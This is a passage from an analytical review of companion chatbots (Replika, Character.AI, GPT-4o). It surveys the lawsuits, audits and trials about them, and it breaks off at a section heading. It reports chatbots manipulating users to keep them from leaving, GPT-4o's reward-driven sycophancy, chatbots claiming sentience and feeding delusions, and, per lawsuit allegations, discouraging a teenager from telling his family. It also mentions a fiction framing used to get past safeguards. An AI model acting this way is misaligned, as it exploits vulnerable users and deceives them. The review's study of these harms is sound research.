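It is also unclear which part of Replika helped. At the time, the app combined its language model with scripts written by clinical psychologists for therapeutic conversations, and it referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Chatbots without these features may do much worse. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, cites the 3% alongside a test in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. The students' accounts also don't show that erotic role-play helped anyone. Luka could have removed it and kept the scripts, the referrals and the friendly conversation, though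 users' reactions in 2023 suggest that many felt removing one function changed the whole companion.

### Companions that discourage users from leaving

Supporters of restriction often assume that a chatbot in a personal role will exploit the user's feelings. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested one form of this by having GPT-4o say goodbye to six companion apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played a user who chatted for four exchanges and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at something they would miss. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described it grabbing the user's arm.

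PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

The team then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When the chatbot replied, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. When it said "I exist solely for you, remember?", they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity explained the extra time after the teasing message, while the more forceful ones made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a sample of 250 people who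 kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

The comparison between Replika and Flourish is the most useful for the debate about roles. Both offer a single, emotionally supportive companion, but Replika tried to keep nearly a third of departing users from leaving, while Flourish did this with none. A chatbot can evidently fill a personal role without this behaviour, so a law or company could forbid the behaviour and still allow the role. However, Flourish is only one app, and it also differs from the others in that it presents itself as a "wellness buddy", belongs to a public benefit corporation, and had no paid extras at the time of the study. The business model may explain the difference in behaviour, in which case a rule about farewells would leave companies other ways of keeping people online.

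The audit doesn't show that companies wrote these replies on purpose. Language models learn from fiction and private chat, where people often protest when someone leaves, and many of the characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai come from users who may have wanted a clingy partner. A company can test for such replies and train them out whether or not it intended them, so intent matters more for blame than for safety. But polite farewells would not prevent every kind of dependence. The Replika users who felt responsible for their chatbot's feelings came to feel that way over months of conversation, and a single guilt-inducing goodbye would have contributed little.

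### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from minors

Character.AI offers many characters, most of them written by its users, and it accepted people from the age of 13. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had financed it, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that months of intimate conversation with the chatbots amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his breakdown and death. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the case ended in a settlement. This left open whether a court would have held the company responsible. Other families brought similar claims.

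Some of Character.AI's failures were failures of moderation. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes suicide-themed characters that her publication found shortly after Garcia sued. They were presented as skilled in suicide prevention, but they drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One acted offended when a tester wanted human help and discouraged them from contacting a hotline. Better filters could remove such characters and still let teenagers talk to the rest.

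On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. The company referred to questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", in a passage quoted by Futurism's *Scratch That*. This is an argument against the role itself, since it would apply even to a chatbot that never said anything obscene or dangerous. Futurism points out that the announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits. It is therefore unclear how much the company had changed its mind about companionship and how much it was reducing its legal risk.

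Minors could at first chat for two hours a day, and the company lowered that limit in stages until the deadline, according to Fortune (2025). To identify minors, it combined its own age model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The model used signals such as the kinds of characters a user chose. The company replaced conversation with tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. Teenagers could still read their old chats but not continue them, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This was a partial substitute for teenagers who had used the service to write fiction, but it did little for those who had used it to talk about a bad day.

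Child safety advocates praised the decision, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also reports doubts about whether the age checks would work. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for an American technology policy institute, opposes blanket bans and age verification in general. It favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to tools that help them. This proposal suits the suicide characters well, but is less suited to harms such as dependence, which build up over many conversations that look harmless individually.

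### The teenagers and the company after the change

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, give the broadest picture of how teenagers write about companion chatbots. They used software to search 895,600 Reddit posts for those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, and ended with quotations from 3,930 posts. The posters described comfort, a chance to explore who they were, and practice for difficult conversations. They also described dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not protect them from guilt or grief. Service changes and interruptions also distressed them, much as they had distressed Replika's adult users.

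These posts cannot show how common each experience is. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, and the software that extracted quotations was instructed to look for dependence and loneliness, so contented users were less likely to appear. The researchers also did not follow individual teenagers before and after the Character.AI change, so they could not measure its effect.

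Teenagers who lost Character.AI could still talk to other chatbots, most obviously ChatGPT, the favourite in the Bangor University survey. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the American group Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas. If many of Character.AI's teenagers switched to ChatGPT, the change may have shifted some of the risk from one company to another. A restriction by a single company can still protect teenagers who don't switch to another chatbot, and it may do more good if Character.AI's role-play was more absorbing than ordinary conversation with an assistant.

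Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. The bankruptcy does not show that a companion service cannot survive without minors. According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, the chief executive had said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users gave their age as under 18. The true share may have been higher, since some children lie about their age, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also finds that the company was spending far more than it could afford.

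The bankruptcy may lead to another withdrawal, this time for adults. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would keep the service running while it looked for a buyer and wind it down if no workable offer came. A sale could give users' chat histories to a company they did not choose. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a personal blog, describes a $10 million offer for assets that include these histories, on the condition that they can be transferred without asking users again.

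### Sudden or gradual, for everyone or by age

Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days' notice, a shrinking daily chat allowance and access to their old conversations, while Replika gave its users no notice. The slower method seems likely to be kinder, because it leaves time to say goodbye and find other company. But nobody measured the two groups in the same way, and they differed in age, service and what they had lost, so these cases don't show how much a gradual withdrawal helps.

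The two companies also withdrew different things. Replika's users kept a companion that now rejected them in each conversation, while Character.AI's teenage users could no longer talk to their characters. If De Freitas and colleagues are right about identity discontinuity, advance notice alone would not have helped Replika's users much, because they would still have faced the changed companion afterward. A company that wants to end a romantic role may do less harm by ending it openly than by making the same persona cold.

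*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test of stopping. The researchers built a role-play service modelled on Character.AI and had 102 adults use it daily for a week, then go a week without it. Participants who had few problems at the start stayed fairly stable. Those who were more depressed, lonely or anxious felt some relief while using it, but their moods varied more, and some had worse depressive symptoms after the week without it. The researchers conclude that short-term relief can hide a longer decline. An opponent of restriction could equally conclude that taking the chatbot away caused the harm. The study can't show which interpretation is right, because every participant stopped at the same time and no group kept using the service for comparison. It also excluded people with serious mental health conditions, for whom a sudden withdrawal might matter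 most.

Character.AI's removal by age spared adults, which is its main advantage over what Luka did. But Character.AI removed more for the users it affected, since a 16-year-old lost harmless conversation along with the rest. Removal by age also relies on age assurance, whose errors affect many people in a large service. Suppose that 2 million of 20 million users are minors, and that a check identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would miss 200,000 minors and wrongly block 900,000 adults, some of whom would have to hand over an identity document to get their companion back. A stricter check would catch more minors but also block more adults.

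## ChatGPT and GPT-4o, a general assistant that became a companion for some users

Most people came to ChatGPT for help with homework, code or an email, whereas users of Replika and Character.AI were mostly looking for company. Some ChatGPT users nevertheless ended up confiding in it every night. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and which had not been a primary focus.

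Most of them were talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI withdrew one version of it for being too flattering, replaced the model, brought it back after protests and finally removed it from ChatGPT. By then several families were suing the company over deaths they blamed on GPT-4o.

### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that agreed with users far too readily. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April the company rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

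OpenAI traced the problem to fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and each has a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

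A small change in the weights of the training signals can be enough to push a model towards flattery. Suppose a student asks for an opinion of her essay. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the score and user ratings for 20%, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. At 70% and 30%, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8, and training then favors flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights.

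OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Those reactions were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it.

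Sycophancy is a reason to restrict chatbots to search and tasks, because companies get weaker feedback on personal conversations, where flattery can do the most harm. For many tasks, users' approval is a reasonable guide to quality, since a passenger sent to the wrong platform soon finds out. But a user whom a chatbot encourages to cut off her mother may be grateful for years without learning whether the advice was good. Restriction would still leave developers with sycophancy to fix, because it also affects tasks such as giving opinions of essays.

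OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back models that behaved poorly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to give them more control over how ChatGPT behaves. The explanation is fairly candid, though it comes from the company itself and covers only a few days in April. OpenAI restored a version that many users already loved, which plaintiffs in later lawsuits also described as sycophantic.

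### Replacement, return and removal

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold and protested online, often under the slogan "Keep4o". OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). But it restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so free users who had become attached to it had to subscribe to keep using it.

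On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI now considered newer models good enough to replace it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

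The 0.1% figure understates how much the model mattered to those who could use it. The total apparently includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users. The daily count also omits subscribers who talked to GPT-4o only at weekends or after a bad day. With several hundred million people using ChatGPT, 0.1% is several hundred thousand people. Most of them may have had no emotional tie to the model, and some just liked its prose.

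Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers with companions, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). OpenAI also left the model available at first to developers who connect their own software to it, so a user with some technical skill could rebuild a companion outside ChatGPT. Users who moved to a newer model could lose that one too. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the models whose improvements were supposed to make the change acceptable, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

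### What users valued and lost

Studies of people with AI partners suggest that many did not seek one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) analysed 1,506 popular posts from a Reddit forum for people in such relationships. In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship began unintentionally, often while the person was using a chatbot for something practical, and in 6.5% the person sought it. About a quarter described benefits such as less loneliness or better mental health, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. As in the Replika forums, members are probably more attached than most users, so these percentages don't apply to ChatGPT users in general. The accounts of how relationships began are more useful because they show the same drift into companionship that Anthropic noticed with Claude.

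The protest over GPT-4o was partly about work. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some people had built the model into their professional routines, and others had lost what they saw as a unique companion. Lai found that the loss of choice did much to turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. In the Replika case, by contrast, nearly everyone was protesting about a relationship. Because people used GPT-4o for both work and companionship, OpenAI could not remove the companion without also taking a tool from novelists and programmers.

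Users also lost different things in each withdrawal. The rollback in April 2025 ended a few days of excessive praise, and few users seem to have missed it. In August people lost a familiar character overnight. ChatGPT could still draw on its notes about a user's break-up, but it now used a different model. Replika companions had similarly kept their names after the update changed them. In February subscribers had time to say goodbye and save their conversations. Some could try to move the persona elsewhere, as the ten women interviewed by Feng and colleagues had done with their own memory files. Nobody has shown how well such a transfer works for people in distress, or whether the users who lost GPT-4o became lonelier or turned to other people.

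### *Raine v. OpenAI*

On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after the protest, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April. The family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says this was the first wrongful death suit against the company. No court has yet decided whether the family's claims are true.

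The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. At first, they say, it encouraged him to think positively, but from January it gave him information about suicide methods and repeatedly discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software kept flagging his messages but nobody acted. They also blame ChatGPT's design, including its human-like language, displays of empathy, and an instruction to assume that users mean well. They say OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, and that it shortened safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner.

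OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before using it, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere. It also said he got around the safeguards by claiming to be writing about a character, and that he broke the terms of use.

Both sides could be right about what the chatbot wrote, because a model can recommend a helpline one day and encourage secrecy another. The chat records may show what Adam read, but it is harder to establish from them what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT. The defence is likely to concentrate on that question.

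In the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say that this had happened to Adam. The admission matters for the debate about roles because people who treat a chatbot as a confidant, the use that most needs safeguards, often write hundreds of messages, while people looking up a train seldom do.

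Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it rolled back in April. His family's allegations therefore concern an earlier version of GPT-4o, and if they are true, the rollback could not have been a sufficient remedy.

A limit on conversation length, like the one Microsoft set for Bing, would end a chat before the safeguards weakened. But it may also leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to late at night. Handing the conversation to a person would avoid this, though it requires staff at all hours and some loss of privacy.

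### The lawsuits since then

Other families sued after the Raines did, and a court order in February 2026 brought many of their suits together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The cases share questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, an organisation on the plaintiffs' side. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by late July, when the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. On 1 December, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33.

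Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects what the families must prove. Under strict product liability, they would have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused the injury, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, to which this rule would not apply. The families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects like any others. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal. If the families lose on this point, they can still claim negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

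One of the newer cases is difficult for the idea of limiting chatbots to tasks. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophical mentor and introduced dark ideas without being asked. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the chatbot's messages had made his son believe that a character like his was bound to suffer. Mathias died in April 2026. According to the family's suit, he had begun to express suicidal thoughts in late March, and ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

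OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts by then, so if the family's account is accurate, the danger was not limited to that model. A ban on friendship and romance would not have covered these conversations either, which began with an ordinary question about a book. A school assistant that could not discuss Stoicism would be of little use, so protection would have to come from recognising that the conversation had moved from philosophy to the boy's own death.

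Some cases concern adults. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man who killed his mother and then himself, claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions of conspiracy. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the case or pause it for a related one in state court. The judge made no finding about the company's conduct.

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, and 42 states jointly demanded records on how it keeps users engaged and how it handles sycophancy and minors, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed its own suit. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

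The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and suicide, the collection of children's data, and autonomous agents that hacked other companies. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and make them dependent. A deception claim depends largely on what a company said and knew, so the states may have an easier case to prove than a family that has to show what caused a single death. But if the states win on deception, OpenAI might only have to describe ChatGPT more honestly, and that would not necessarily decide whether ChatGPT may act as a confidant.

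OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Neither figure rules out a serious problem. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for algebra may also turn to it in despair, and the average can be low even if some teenagers use it heavily. If 95 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day and five spend 100 minutes, the average is 14.5 minutes.

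### Estimates of distress, and the records of 19 users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in their conversations. In a given week, about 0.15% of users expressed suicidal thoughts or plans. The same share seemed emotionally attached to the chatbot at the expense of their mental health or relationships, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000. The groups probably overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

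These numbers are large enough to justify a great deal of safety work, but they include many people who would have been in distress without ChatGPT and some whom it may have helped. Because the signs of distress are so rare, small detection errors can distort the counts. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false cases a week. It could also miss people who hide their feelings or describe them indirectly.

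The figure for emotional reliance comes closest to measuring a harm of the personal role itself. If it is right, about 0.15% of users, or one in 670, are over-attached in a given week. Supporters of allowing personal roles can point out how small that share is, while supporters of restriction can compare it with the share who use ChatGPT for companionship. If that share is 4%, which is Pew's figure for American adults, the number of over-attached users would equal nearly 4% of the companionship users. This is only a rough upper estimate, because nobody knows whether all the over-attached users belong to that group.

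In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat records of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group for such users, and others had appeared in news stories. The records contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a delusional belief or a declaration of love, and applied them to the whole collection.

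Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and 69 user messages expressed suicidal thoughts. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Romantic declarations and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, which fits OpenAI's admission about long exchanges. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to profess love, but professing love may also keep the user talking.

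The study can't show how common such harm is, because the researchers chose 19 people who reported it. The study also had no comparison group of equally heavy users who were unharmed, so patterns that look dangerous in these records might also appear in contented relationships with chatbots. The percentages describe messages rather than people, so one very prolific user could affect them considerably. The study is still valuable to developers because it shows what to look for. For example, a company could train a chatbot to stop claiming sentience while still allowing it to comfort people.

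### Serving both purposes in one product

OpenAI has kept the assistant and companion roles in a single product, ChatGPT, and tried to vary its behaviour according to what users choose, what they write and how old they are.

ChatGPT's personality settings let users pick a base style and adjust traits such as warmth, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 22 January 2026, a week before it announced the end of GPT-4o, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2's everyday version more conversational. The settings suit both a programmer who wants terse answers and a widower who wants a friendlier tone. They offer little protection against dependence, because the people most at risk may choose the warmest style. Making a model warmer can also make it less accurate. OpenAI made the January change through the system prompt, so it could change a user's companion again overnight.

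In September 2025 OpenAI began routing some sensitive messages to a slower reasoning model, which it considered better at following safety rules in difficult conversations. The student could get help with her essay from one model and an answer about her despair from another in the same chat. Routing addresses the conflict between purposes, as long as the software detects when a message is sensitive. It also annoyed subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o and found another model answering when they wrote about their feelings. For someone who uses GPT-4o as a companion, the switch is a brief version of what Replika's users went through, and it happens when they are upset.

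A router that judges one message at a time can miss a slow decline in a user's state of mind. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced safety updates meant to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges over time from subtle or changing cues. This is the right problem to work on, given the company's earlier admission and the allegations about Mathias Habib, who had died the month before. But tracking someone's state of mind more accurately over weeks requires more information about their private life.

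OpenAI relies on age prediction to identify minors. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) described a system that would estimate whether a user is under 18 and automatically move those who seem to be into a more protected version. OpenAI began introducing the system in January 2026, and adults mistaken for minors can regain full access by proving their age. In August it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversation.

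The teenage version of ChatGPT restricts certain subjects but leaves its general role largely open, a milder limit than Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors. People disagree about whether the teenage version works. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate this version, though the states doubt that ChatGPT is now any less dangerous. After finding failures in its tests, Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. This would protect some teenagers but take away a tool that most of them use for school.

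Altman also announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. OpenAI missed that date, and in March 2026 it postponed this "adult mode" again without setting a new date. The plan depends on age prediction, since a minor mistaken for an adult would gain access to sexual material and lose the protections for teenagers. It would also expand ChatGPT's role in the direction that Luka abandoned in 2023, in a product that far more people use for homework or work.

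## Trials that assigned people to personal or task conversations

Surveys reach more typical chatbot users than lawsuits, which draw attention to people whom chatbots may have harmed, or fan forums, which attract people who love them. But even a good survey can't easily show whether chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people have more reason to talk to one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely adults and 10% of the others use a chatbot for company. Half of the 160 users would be lonely, compared with 14% of non-users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

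Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who talks to which chatbot, or about what. In a large enough trial, each group will have about the same share of lonely people, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the conversations. This holds only for what the researchers assigned. If participants choose how long to talk, a link between long conversations and loneliness is as hard to interpret as in a survey.

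### Relief within fifteen minutes

People tend to feel less lonely just after talking to a friendly chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by about seven points both among people who talked to an AI companion and among those who exchanged messages with a stranger. It rose by five points among people who did nothing and showed no significant change among those who watched YouTube. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

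In a later experiment, the same team compared a companion with a task-limited chatbot. They gave GPT-4 three prompts and had 1,381 people each talk to one version for 15 minutes. The first version, a companion called "Jessie", was caring and friendly. The second, a general assistant, would discuss many subjects, but formally and without emotion. The third helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, and declined everything else.

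| Version of GPT-4 | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | How far users felt heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| Unemotional assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Task-limited tool | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

All three versions used the same model, so the difference came from the prompt and a few details of the display. Feeling heard explained most of the companion's advantage, and the chatbot's perceived competence explained less. This is good evidence that lonely people lose something when a company narrows a chatbot's role, at least in the short term.

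The experiment probably exaggerates the loss, though. Fifteen minutes with a program that only converts units is tedious, and few people would turn to one for company. Even the assistant was more impersonal than ChatGPT usually is. It displayed "Processing your request, please wait" before each reply and labeled every message as AI-generated. The gap between a companion and an ordinary general-purpose chatbot is probably smaller.

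Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since they answered questions about loneliness before and after the chat. In a final experiment, the team asked about loneliness only after the chat, and people who had talked to the companion were still less lonely than those who had used the limited tool.

### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. On average, the chatbot users' loneliness fell from 36.6 points before each day's conversation to 30.7 after it. But there is no sign that this relief accumulated, since loneliness over the week fell by 0.9 points a day among chatbot users and by 1.4 points a day in the control group.

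Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, built a chatbot called Sam whose supportive replies followed principles from research on relationships. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to chat with Sam, text a fellow student they did not know, or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no more effective than writing in the journal.

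This result is compatible with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured. Li told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to a chatbot, and Folk suggested that chatbots may be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company. The trial found no benefit from the chatbot, but it didn't show harm either, because the chatbot group did no worse than the journal group. New students are surrounded by other new students who also want friends, whereas a housebound widower may have nobody to text, so his alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone.

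*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. The trial had 183 participants, and its control group played word games, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). If the groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) Many effects in larger trials are half that size or less, so this trial could easily have missed effects that small.

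### Personal and impersonal topics in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In the best-known trial on this subject, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned people to personal or impersonal conversations with ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who agreed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers divided them at random into nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of chatbot and three kinds of conversation.

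One chatbot was ordinary ChatGPT in text, one spoke in a neutral, professional manner, and one spoke more expressively. Some participants could talk about anything. Others received a personal prompt each day, such as asking the chatbot to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for. The rest received a daily impersonal prompt, such as asking how historical events had shaped modern technology. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

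In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot and reported that people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent and with less problematic use. They also reported that people who used either chatbot voice appeared to do better than people who used text, though this advantage faded among those who talked for longer. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended conversation.

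The last result suggests that people can become dependent on a chatbot without talking about anything personal, which would weaken the case for limiting chatbots to tasks. The result may be due to the measure of dependence, which included feeling a need for the chatbot as well as distress at being apart from it. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to explain things might say they need it without being attached to it.

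But the result is weak because the researchers assigned only the topic, and the topic affected how long people talked. People who chose their own subjects talked for six minutes a day on average, and people with impersonal prompts for just under five. Someone who spends 20 minutes a day on set questions about the history of technology is probably keener on chatbots than someone who spends 20 minutes on a subject of their own choice. Comparing people who talked for the same length of time therefore means comparing groups that probably differed from the start, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

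Fang and colleagues later revised their conclusions. The abstract of the new version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions and omits the earlier finding about impersonal conversation. So the trial doesn't show that personal conversation makes people lonelier or more dependent, or that impersonal conversation protects them, but it doesn't rule out either effect. Participants spent an average of only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and after the first week their dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most had little attachment that a change of topic could affect.

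In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results. In the first version, they were lonelier, socialised less, were more dependent on the chatbot and showed more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Using the chatbot more may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more. Folk told 404 Media that a similar pattern might be a feedback loop, but warned that other changes in people's lives could explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

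Even the heaviest user in this trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, probably far less than the people in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average over the month, but because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused the changes.

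### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

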